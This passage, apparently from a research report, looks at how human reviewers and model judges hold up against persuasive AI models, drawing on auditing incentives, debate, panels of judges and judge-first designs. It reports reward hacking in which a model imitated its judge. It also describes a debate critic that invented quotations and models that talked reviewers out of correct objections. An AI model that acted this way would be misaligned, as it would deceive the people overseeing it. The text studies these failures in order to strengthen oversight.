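Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable even with backchecks. Higher pay without backchecks would probably have achieved little. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees above the usual price, but an auditor who had previously measured nothing would have had to spend about 26,000 more on travel and laboratory costs to do the work properly. That auditor could have made more money by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent readings.

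The bonus for accuracy began a year after the other changes, so the timing gives some indication of its effect. When it began, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by 0.257 standard deviations relative to the other plants, after declining through the first year. The new system's auditors were already reporting higher readings before the bonus, so the other changes must also have contributed. But the bonus began at every plant under the new system at the same time, so the jump is not experimental evidence. The researchers had also shown the auditors how the scoring formula applied to their first-year readings, and this feedback may also have improved their reports.

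The experiment measured false reports, not whether auditors backed down. An auditor who never sampled the waste water had no finding to give up when the plant's manager complained. The result therefore applies most directly to reviewers who approve a model's output without checking it. It applies to reviewers who back down only to the extent that the same incentives discourage both checking and standing firm.

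Backchecks can also fail over time. Duflo and colleagues followed the system for only two years and warn that backcheckers might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Sharing profits across an office or a whole firm

Accounting firms can limit how much one partner's income depends on one client. In *The effects of performance-based profit-sharing schemes and client pressure*, Das, Chong and colleagues tested whether this makes auditors less willing to give way to clients. They recruited 95 experienced auditors, mainly from the United States, through an online research panel. Most were directors or managers, and 11 were partners.

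Each participant played the partner auditing an electronics company that was discussing a merger. The company had set aside $2 million for obsolete inventory, and the audit team thought it should be $7 million. Half of the participants read that partners' bonuses came from the profits of their local office, and the other half read that they came from the profits of the whole national firm.

The researchers also varied the pressure, with wording adapted from Koch and Salterio's experiment. In the explicit version, the finance chief warned that management would probably appoint a new auditor if the firm reduced the company's profit. In the implicit version, participants only had the impression that this might happen. They then gave the smallest allowance they would accept without qualifying their audit opinion. The averages were:

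| Source of the bonus | Implicit pressure | Explicit pressure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local office's profits | $5.02 million | $4.39 million | $0.63 million |
| Whole firm's profits | $5.30 million | $5.05 million | $0.25 million |

Auditors accepted lower allowances when their bonus came from the local office and when the pressure was explicit. Both differences were statistically significant in one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction.

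Das and colleagues also conclude that sharing profits across the whole firm protects auditors from pressure. The averages are consistent with this, since explicit pressure lowered the allowance by $0.25 million under firm-wide sharing and by $0.63 million under the other scheme. But the standard interaction test, which checks whether the effect of pressure depends on the scheme, was not significant (p = 0.199). The researchers base their conclusion on a planned contrast, which weights each group to match the prediction (p = 0.037). Their weights mostly compare the two bonus schemes, so the contrast could be significant even if pressure had the same effect under both.

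It is also unclear why the bonus mattered. When the researchers asked participants how much their bonus depended on this audit, both groups gave the same average answer, 3.38 on a four-point scale. The participants apparently did not feel the difference in personal stake that was supposed to produce the result.

Before any negotiation began, every group was ready to accept at least $1.7 million less than the audit team's estimate. These answers show the positions auditors would bring to a negotiation, not how they would respond to the client's arguments. An auditor with a low minimum might never have to make a visible concession, because the client could meet that minimum immediately.

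### When inspectors find fewer problems

The PCAOB inspects American audits, a role like that of the engineering colleges in Gujarat. Its inspectors record a serious deficiency when an auditor did not gather enough evidence to support the audit opinion. Such a deficiency doesn't prove that the accounts were wrong or that the auditor gave in to the client.

In 2025, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 8 percent of the audits they reviewed at the four largest firms, down from 20 percent in 2024 and 26 percent in both 2022 and 2023. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives rates of 12 percent for 2020 and 16 percent for 2021, so the rate had also changed sharply before.

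The latest fall could mean that auditors did better work or that inspectors reported fewer of the problems that existed:

deficiency rate = share of audits that are deficient × share of deficient audits that inspectors report

Suppose that 30 percent of audits were deficient in 2024 and inspectors reported two thirds of them, which gives the published 20 percent. The published rate would fall to 8 percent if 12 percent of audits were now deficient and inspectors still reported two thirds of them, or if 30 percent were still deficient and inspectors reported only about a quarter.

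In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, suspects that weaker inspection explains the fall in the Big Four's deficiency rate between 2024 and 2025. He puts the odds of such a fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. Had the earlier trend continued, the rate would have been between 14 and 17 percent. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget.

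Audit firms can also challenge draft findings in private. The previous year's reports on the four firms all had the same date, but the latest were dated between May 21 and July 22, 2026. Kramer thinks successful challenges may explain the delays, but acknowledges that this is speculation because the process is confidential.

Other evidence is mixed. EY, whose rate fell from 28 to 5 percent, told Thomson Reuters that the drop resulted directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents the profession, notes that reports on the six largest firms identified only one restatement among the inspected audits, though errors can take years to surface. However, Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's fines fell by half in 2025, which shows weaker punishment but not necessarily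 weaker detection.

Later figures don't fit either explanation neatly. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, reports that the rate also fell from 52 to 18 percent at annually inspected American firms outside the global networks. Special leniency towards the four largest firms would not explain this. General leniency might, but then the rate should also have fallen at the global networks' foreign firms, where it rose from 24 to 26 percent. The PCAOB's chairman says the regulator is still trying to identify the causes.

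The low waiver rate of 2002 was hard to interpret for a similar reason. The researchers in Gujarat could distinguish better reporting from weaker checking because they had independent readings from both groups of plants.

An employer that backchecks reviewers of AI output could give the backcheckers some outputs with planted errors. If the backcheckers kept catching 90 percent of the planted errors while finding fewer real errors in approved outputs, the reviewers' approvals would probably have improved. If the backcheckers began missing planted errors too, the lower count of real errors would be weak evidence that the reviewers had improved. For this test to work, the planted errors would have to be about as hard to spot as real ones.

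### What it costs a reviewer to keep an objection

Employers pay reviewers and may reward them for speed, approvals or on-time delivery. A reviewer who argues with a model can lose these rewards, even when nobody wants errors to get through.

Better incentives can't help a reviewer whom the model has convinced. The quiz takers who talked to Claude earned money for right answers but still often followed it towards wrong ones. Incentives matter more for a reviewer who still believes the objection but finds it too hard to keep defending.

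Suppose a reviewer earns 2 euros per output and normally spends four minutes on each. The reviewer correctly objects to a growth rate, and the model replies with a page of argument. Approving the output now takes no extra time. Keeping the objection takes 12 minutes, because the reviewer has to read the reply, check the source and record a reason. The reviewer could have finished three more outputs in that time, so keeping the objection costs the reviewer 6 euros.

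The employer can offset this cost by backchecking some outputs and charging a penalty for wrong decisions. Let *c* be the cost of keeping the objection, *k* the share of outputs that the employer backchecks, and *F* the penalty. A reviewer who is certain of being right expects to lose *kF* by conceding and *c* by holding firm. Keeping the objection therefore pays if

*F* > *c*/*k*

At the Gujarat backcheck rate of 20 percent, the penalty would have to exceed 6/0.2 = 30 euros, or an hour's pay. This assumes that backcheckers catch every error. If they caught only 44 percent, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, the penalty would have to exceed 68 euros.

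Reviewers are seldom certain, and the employer should also penalise mistaken objections. Suppose that the penalty is the same for both kinds of mistake, and let *q* be the reviewer's own estimate of the chance that the objection is correct. Conceding then costs *qkF* on average, and holding firm costs *c* + (1 − *q*)*kF*. Keeping the objection pays if

*kF*(2*q* − 1) > *c*

The table gives the penalty that would have to be exceeded when a dispute costs the reviewer 6 euros and backchecks are always right:

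| Outputs backchecked | Reviewer is certain | Reviewer is 75% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €120 | €240 |
| 10% | €60 | €120 |
| 20% | €30 | €60 |
| 50% | €12 | €24 |

With a 20 percent backcheck rate and a 60-euro penalty, a reviewer who is 70 percent sure of an objection would still do better by giving in. The employer would lose an objection that is probably right, because the reviewer bears the cost of the dispute.

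Paying the reviewer for the time solves this more directly than a larger penalty. If the reviewer receives 6 euros for the 12 minutes, *c* falls to zero, and the reviewer is better off keeping the objection whenever *q* is above one half. The Gujarat fee had a similar purpose, since it was high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.

But paying for disputes can be expensive. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, reviewers raised 44 correct objections and 90 mistaken ones. If every objection led to a 12-minute dispute, the employer would pay 804 euros on top of the usual 2,000. Reviewers might also start disputes to earn more, so the employer would still need backchecks and penalties.

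When approving an error does ten times as much harm as rejecting a sound output, the employer can make the penalty for approving an error ten times the penalty for a mistaken objection. If the employer also pays for time spent on disputes, a reviewer would gain by keeping any objection with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being correct. Reviewers would then keep more of their correct objections, but the employer would have to accept many mistaken ones.

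Paying a bonus for every objection would be a mistake. Suppose the employer pays 10 euros for each objection the reviewer maintains, and the dispute still costs the reviewer 6 euros in lost time. Without backchecks, the reviewer earns 4 euros by objecting to a sound output. At a backcheck rate of 20 percent, the penalty for a mistaken objection would have to exceed 20 euros for such objections to lose the reviewer money on average. The Gujarat researchers avoided this incentive by basing the bonus on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks, not on how many violations the auditor reported.

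## Adding an opposing model or more judges

Pay and backchecks give a reviewer a reason to stick to a correct objection, but they don't help the reviewer find the flaw in a persuasive defence. A second model that argues the other side might. In the sales report example, it could restate the reviewer's objection, redo the calculation and point out that the table of quarterly results has no bearing on the growth rate. The reviewer would then only have to judge which argument is better. A concurring partner can do something similar for an auditor by raising a correction again after the client has talked the auditor out of it.

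*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) argues that models competing for a judge's verdict have an incentive to find and explain subtle flaws that a person lacks the expertise, care or time to notice. The argument depends on models getting better at refuting claims as they get better at defending them.

### An experiment on unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether an opponent helps people judge claims outside their expertise. They analysed answers from 507 people recruited through Prolific. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics, such as nuclear fusion, 3D-printed organs and images of black holes. On supersonic aircraft, for instance, judges had to decide whether the United States in the 1970s had banned supersonic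 passenger flights, holding back an existing market, or had funded research into such flights and given up because they were not viable.

Judges chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then either read a debate or questioned a single adviser, for three rounds in both cases, and answered again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the adviser and both debaters, with at most 100 words per turn. Each person judged only one exchange. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

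| | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 80 | 92 |
| Accuracy before | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Accuracy after | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Correct first answers dropped | 18 of 41 (44%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Wrong first answers dropped | 16 of 39 (41%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |

Debate raised accuracy by 16 points, a statistically significant gain, while the change with one adviser was small enough to be due to chance. Part of the gain from debate arose because that group started ten points lower and had more mistakes to correct. At the reversal rates in the table, a group that started at 51.3 percent would have reached 63 percent after a debate, a gain of about 12 points.

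As with the COVID-19 claims, the two formats differed mainly in how often judges abandoned correct answers. Judges did so four times as often after questioning a single adviser, but they corrected wrong answers about as often in either format. Only 22 people abandoned a correct answer, but a gap this wide would arise by chance less than once in a hundred such experiments.

The opposing model may not explain the whole difference between the groups. People in the debate group read a finished transcript, while those with one adviser wrote questions and got replies addressed to them. Some people with one adviser may have given in because they were arguing with the model themselves. But judges in the COVID-19 experiment could question the debaters, and debate halved harmful reversals there too.

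The wrong side also had an awkward case to make, because Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue from a general belief about the topic. On supersonic policy, the wrong side had to argue as though nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and its opponent could reply that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. A model defending an honest mistake in a sales report will seldom be so easy to refute. Despite the wrong side's handicap, judges who had started with the false general belief were right only 44 percent of the time after the debate.

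What people learned from a debate may not have carried over to other questions. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing. A reviewer who learns from a debate that one growth rate is wrong may be no better at judging the next figure.

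### Votes and discussions

An organisation could also ask several people to judge the same exchange. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues examined this by sorting 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three. The members of each group had read the same debate, and the researchers counted the answers they gave before any discussion.

They counted the votes both by simple majority and by weighted voting, which adds up the confidence ratings on each side. If two judges choose statement A with confidences of 40 and 45 and a third chooses B with 90, B wins the weighted vote by 90 to 85, although A would win by simple majority.

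The debate raised the accuracy of weighted votes from 45.8 to 65.3 percent and of simple majorities from 43.1 to 62.5 percent. With each method, 14 more of the 72 groups were correct after the debate. Weighting led by two groups both before and after, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer it.

Voting strengthens whichever answer most individuals favour. If three independent judges are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right 64.8 percent of the time, but if each is right only 40 percent of the time, their majority is right 35.2 percent of the time. The people who had questioned one adviser gave the correct final answer 48.8 percent of the time, and a majority of three such independent judges would be right only about 48 percent of the time. Carro and colleagues did not test votes after a single adviser, so their result does not show that three reviewers can outvote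 one persuasive model.

If reviewers voted after arguing with a model, weighting their votes by confidence might also give the most weight to those it had persuaded. Confidence ratings carried some information after debates, since judges with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all judges. But the single adviser raised average confidence from 57 to 73 without making people more accurate.

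Discussion did less for accuracy than voting, although the results are not directly comparable because the discussion figures describe individuals and the voting figures describe groups. Carro and colleagues had 127 people read a debate and then talk it over in small online groups for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it. Seven people abandoned a correct answer and six abandoned a wrong one, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Another 105 people each talked with two models that took opposite sides, and their accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, which could be chance. The discussions gave people more confidence without a clear gain in accuracy.

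### Models in the judge's seat

Panels of people are slow and expensive, and a company might prefer to let other models settle disputes. Carro and colleagues gave the same questions to eight models that were weaker than the debaters by standard benchmarks:

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
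| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. The larger models could probably answer most of the questions from their training data, so debate had little to add. The small models had more to gain from debate but judged it badly. Gemma was right 68 percent of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 27 percent when it came second.

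The researchers also assigned some model judges a false general belief so that they would often be wrong. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 percent but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7 to 5.6 percent. The prompts told the judges both to answer from the assigned belief and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so a judge that kept a false belief may have been following instructions.

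*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helped model judges only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In tests on programming and logic problems, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. By the same reasoning, a second model would add little for a human reviewer who already spots errors better than that model does.

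In panels of identical models, judges in the minority abandoned correct answers at a higher rate than they adopted them, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Carro and colleagues built the panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4, assigned a true belief to some copies and a false one to the rest, and let them discuss the debate for three rounds. In panels of three, a lone judge with the true belief abandoned the correct answer in 25.8 percent of cases, while a lone judge with the false belief adopted it in 17.7 percent. In panels of seven, the rates for minority judges were 16.5 and 8.6 percent. Discussions among people showed no comparable pattern.

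Panels that mixed models did better. In mixed panels of seven, minority judges who held the correct belief gave it up in 11.1 percent of cases, and those who held the false belief corrected themselves in 27.8 percent. The judges in the mixed panels also had different assigned personalities and backgrounds, so mixing models may not fully explain the difference.

Minority judges switched 54 percent of the time when the panel was required to agree, compared with 25 percent when it wasn't. The requirement also lowered the accuracy of uniform panels from 49 to 44 percent, although the researchers counted the 4.1 percent of panels that never agreed as wrong, which could account for much of that fall. If a company does use a panel of models, separate votes look safer than a forced consensus.

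### When the second model makes the same mistake

A second model is most useful if it fails on different questions from the first. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models check answers to questions about medical images without telling them which model had written each answer. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models. A new session with the same model therefore provides a weak second opinion.

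Switching to another company's model helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. When models make the same mistakes, each extra vote adds less information. If *n* judges have an average correlation *r* between their errors,

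number of independent votes = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Pairs from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, barely above the 0.39 for pairs from different companies. Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to four to six independent votes on the same tasks, assuming the people are interchangeable.

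Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap even more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. The models were right about 92 percent of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula, two such models provide only about 1.3 independent opinions. When a second model agrees with the first, the reviewer should therefore not treat this as being outvoted two to one.

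Pairing a leading model with a small open one reduced the correlation to 0.07, but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. On one test, the three leading models voted correctly on 93.3 percent of the questions, compared with 91.5 percent for a panel that mixed strong and weak models. On another, the mixed panel was more accurate, with 71.3 percent correct compared with 68.0 percent for the leading models.

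Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a formula from reliability engineering to show why more copies of one model can't solve this. Let *g* be the chance that a shared weakness makes every copy miss an error, and *q* the chance that a copy misses it for some other reason. With *k* copies,

chance that every copy misses the error = *g* + (1 − *g*)*q*<sup>*k*</sup>

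If *g* is 20 percent and *q* is 50 percent, one copy misses 60 percent of errors and five copies together miss 22.5 percent, but no number of copies can get below 20 percent. Adding a checker that doesn't share the weakness can bring the rate below that. The formula assumes that models with no components in common fail independently, which Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge is optimistic because hard questions are hard for all models. Measurements by Kohli and by Hossain and colleagues support that caution.

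A reviewer from a different model can catch more errors but can also raise more false alarms. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a strong reviewer from another model caught 58 percent of factual errors, compared with 48 percent for a review method that kept the same model. On code, only 36 percent of the other model's warnings were correct, compared with 47 percent for the method that kept the same model.

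Yet the human judges benefited from debates between two copies of the same model, both in the COVID-19 experiment and in the one by Carro and colleagues. The researchers assigned each copy a side, so one copy always argued for the correct answer without having to find it. A reviewer's objection likewise supplies the opposing side. Shared weaknesses should therefore do less harm when a second model argues for an existing objection than when it searches for errors on its own, though it may still fail to see why the objection is right. None of these studies tested a model arguing for a reviewer's own objection.

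### Training with an opponent

Developers can also use debate during training to make persuading the judge less rewarding. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model earned a reward when the judge accepted its solution, whether or not the solution was correct. It learned to insert comments that imitated the judge, and 30 percent of the way through training it did so about 90 percent of the time. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

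In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which was rewarded more when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent in the ordinary version and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded truly correct answers. The gain is small, but accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of falling, which matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

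The debaters learned to exploit the judge when the rules let them. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every exchange, because the judge favoured length. Limiting replies to at most 150 words prevented this, but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors fully. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training probably teaches models to exploit the judge by default. They also cite concurrent work in which a model's solutions improved while its critic learned to fool the judge with spurious criticism.

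Even with the limit, the critic did not become honest. Some versions of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct. By late training it rarely did, and it complained about ambiguous wording when it had no stronger objection. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Letting the first model reply to the critic made the weakened judge more reliable, although those replies also resorted to capital letters and accusations.

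These results all come from mathematics tasks with a model as the judge, and people may resist such tricks better or worse. Even occasional failures could matter if the verdicts are used in training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a few wrong verdicts can lead to large errors in what a model learns. It also describes cases in which a learner with access to a judge does better with a method other than adversarial debate.

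A critic that attacks everything would support a reviewer's mistaken objections as readily as the correct ones, so, like a strict second review, it would help reviewers whose objections are usually right and harm those whose objections are usually wrong. An opponent that halved only the harmful reversals would help both. In the earlier examples, it would raise accuracy from 64 to about 75 percent for the reviewer whose objections are correct 70 percent of the time, and from 57 to 62 percent for the one whose objections are correct a third of the time. The human judges in both experiments corrected their own mistakes about as often with an opponent as without one, but they read debates between models that had not been trained to win.

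## Recording a verdict before reading the model's case

Without using a second model, a reviewer can prepare for a persuasive reply by writing down a judgment before reading the reply. In the sales report example, the reviewer would note that revenue grew by 25 percent, that this follows from the two years' revenue, and that only a corrected revenue figure or a different company definition of growth would change the answer. When the model replied with a table of quarterly results, the reviewer could see that the table was neither of these.

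The note is meant to reduce *anchoring*, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards the first figure or opinion they encounter. It also records doubts that the reviewer never typed into the chat. An employer could see from a dated note that the reviewer once thought the answer was 25 percent. But people who have committed to an answer may defend it even when the model is right.

A reviewer could record a verdict before opening the model's output, or after reading the output but before reading the model's defence of it. Most experiments on the order of these steps test only the first option, with an AI system that gives its advice once. Recording a verdict first is not enough by itself to keep people from backing down. The judges in the COVID-19 experiment did so before a model argued with them, and they still dropped about half of their correct answers when it opposed them.

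### Early experiments on who goes first

*Cognitive forcing* is a term from medicine for measures that interrupt a quick, intuitive decision and make people think it through, such as checklists or a pause before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested such measures on people receiving AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified that ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others either decided first and could then update their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

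When the AI system was wrong, people in the three forcing designs picked the right ingredient 27 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent of those who saw the suggestion immediately. People without any AI advice were right 49 percent of the time, so forcing removed only part of the harm. Across all questions, accuracy was 57 percent with forcing and 56 percent without it. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than simply waiting. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also reports few significant differences between cognitive forcing designs for AI-assisted writing.

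In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI system's assessment together with the X-ray, and eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing it. On the findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who recorded their diagnoses first were right more often when the AI system was wrong (66 percent compared with 62 percent) but less often when it was right (94 percent compared with 96 percent). Their overall accuracy was 90 percent, compared with 91 percent for the others.

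The radiologists who gave their verdict first revised only 5 percent of the findings on which they disagreed with the AI system, although it was more accurate than they were. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion in such cases. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average.

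### Trials from 2025 and 2026

The clearest benefit of judging first comes from a trial with trainee teachers in China, reported in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). Yan randomly assigned 240 trainees to judge first, see AI advice first, or work without AI, and analysed the answers of 218. Each trainee chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom situations. In one, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading advice treated the pupil's silence as a lack of engagement.

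Half of the advice was misleading. On those questions, trainees who judged first chose both the right plan and the right reason 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 37.3 percent of those who saw the advice first. With good advice, the figures were 65.2 and 66.2 percent, not a significant difference. If *m* is the share of advice that is misleading, judging first changes accuracy by

16.2*m* − 1.0(1 − *m*) percentage points

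which is a gain whenever *m* is above about 6 percent. But the loss with good advice is uncertain. Yan's confidence interval allows for a loss of about 12 points, and in that case judging first would pay only if more than about 43 percent of the advice were misleading.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from having doctors give their own diagnosis before seeing the model's. The trial ran from December 2024 to January 2025 with 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. Physicians who saw the model's diagnosis first scored 85 percent. Those who gave their own first scored 82 percent, up from 75 percent before they saw the model's answer. The three-point gap could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, however, physicians who saw the model's answer first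 scored 8.9 points higher, a significant difference.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, had 86 people judge whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI system was right 92.5 percent of the time. In one condition people saw its answer with the photographs, and in another they answered first and saw the AI system's answer only if it differed from theirs. Accuracy was again about the same:

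| Experiment | AI advice first or at once | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues, X-rays of dogs | 91% | 90% |
| Everett and colleagues, medical cases | 85% | 82% |
| Kokje and colleagues, faces | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| Yan, misleading advice | 37.3% | 53.5% |
| Yan, good advice | 66.2% | 65.2% |

These results are consistent if judging first mainly protects people from bad advice. Yan made half of the advice misleading, a far higher share than the AI systems in the other trials got wrong. A reviewer checking a model that errs in one output out of fifty should expect judging first to change average accuracy only a little, but that change could still matter if the one error is serious.

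Judging first doesn't protect against mistakes that the reviewer and the model both make. In the face experiment, people sometimes independently made the same mistake as the AI system, and because they agreed with it, they got no second look. As a result, people who judged first ended up agreeing with a wrong AI answer in 2.8 percent of all decisions, compared with 2.1 percent when they saw the advice immediately.

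Changing how much people defer to an AI system does not always change their accuracy. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study of nearly 800 people who used an AI system to diagnose skin conditions. Seeing the system's answer first made people, including physicians, defer to it more, but the physicians' accuracy held steady when the system was wrong.

Whether the extra step is worth taking may depend on how much time reviewers have. The radiologists who went first took no longer than the others, and Everett and colleagues found a nonsignificant difference of about a minute per case. But *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people writing essays did best with late access to a model when they had enough time, and with early or continuous access when they were rushed. A reviewer with a long queue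 may be more like the rushed writers.

### How often people reversed a recorded answer

Some of these experiments also show how readily people abandoned an answer they had already recorded. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) adds a case in which the model cited sources. Forty-six physicians answered questions on skin disease, saw the model's answer, and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, and they made 110 beneficial changes and 23 harmful ones. The table covers only cases in which either the person or the model was right, but not both. The rates for the face experiment are calculated from its published shares, and Yan's figures allow only minimum values.

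| People who recorded an answer first | Correct answers dropped (*h*) | Wrong answers dropped (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| Yan, one-off advice | at least 16% | at least 36% |
| Kokje and colleagues, one-off advice | 16% | 59% |
| Chanda and colleagues, one-off advice with citations | 35% | 64% |
| COVID-19 judges, a model that argued and answered questions | 51% | 75% |

People in the face experiment were the most selective. They dropped wrong answers 3.7 times as often as correct ones, and their accuracy in these disputes rose from 36 to 68 percent. For the COVID-19 judges, the ratio was only 1.5. The tasks differ too much to attribute the whole gap to the model's arguments, but results from one-off advice clearly don't predict well how firmly people will stick to a recorded verdict in a conversation.

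*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that most research on AI-assisted decisions gives people a single piece of advice, and that exchanges with an AI system can improve people's reliance on it or lead them to rely on it when it is wrong. Everett and colleagues allowed free conversation, but 14 of the 43 physicians who went first entered only what the procedure required. When one physician in the other group objected that the case did not mention a fever, GPT-4 agreed at once. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how reviewers respond when a model defends its output.

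### Keeping the note from the model

Reviewers who write down a verdict first may do better to keep it from the model until the model has given its own. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the physicians who went first pasted their answers into the chat. In a sample of cases, all three of their diagnoses then appeared in the model's supposedly independent list 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the model had not seen them. Such agreement could make a reviewer more confident for no good reason.

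Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how a clinician's notes affect AI diagnoses, using 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published medical cases. When the notes lacked the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. In longer disagreements, some models conformed to the clinician's view and others held rigidly to their own.

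*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests recording the clinician's and the model's judgments separately, before either has access to the other's, but presents this as a hypothesis.

If the reviewer and the model judge independently, a second person can settle their disagreements instead of the first reviewer. Berger and colleagues calculated how well this would have worked in their ten datasets by combining the answers of people who had not seen the AI advice. Accuracy was 4.45 percentage points higher than when one person saw the advice and then decided. In the disputed cases, the tie-breaker would have been right about 62 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the advised person.

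The gain came from correcting people who would have stuck with a wrong answer. When the AI system was right in a dispute, tie-breakers sided with it 71 percent of the time, about twice as often as advised people adopted its answer. But when it was wrong, tie-breakers rejected its answer only 47 percent of the time, whereas advised people usually kept their correct answer. An organisation that uses reviewers mainly to stop serious errors could do worse with this arrangement, which would also require a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

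### Rules for the exchange itself

A reviewer who has recorded a verdict still needs a way to decide which replies should change it. One possible rule is to limit the model's replies. A limit on words has more support than a limit on turns, because AI persuaders lost their lead over expert debaters when they had to write briefly and slowly but took the same number of turns. But Lee's results suggest that a word limit could also suppress good corrections.

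The employer could also require a reply to contain new evidence that the reviewer can check. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether each citation supported the model's answer, which gives some idea of how such a rule might work:

| Physician's view of the citations | Correct answers dropped | Wrong answers dropped |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the model's answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
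| None supports it | 2 of 25 (8%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |

The model was right far more often when its citations seemed to support it. But when physicians thought the citations supported the model, they dropped correct answers nearly as readily as wrong ones. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the pattern. Still, a rule that only requires a source could make a wrong reply more persuasive. The reviewer would also need to check whether the source answers the objection, preferably outside the chat.

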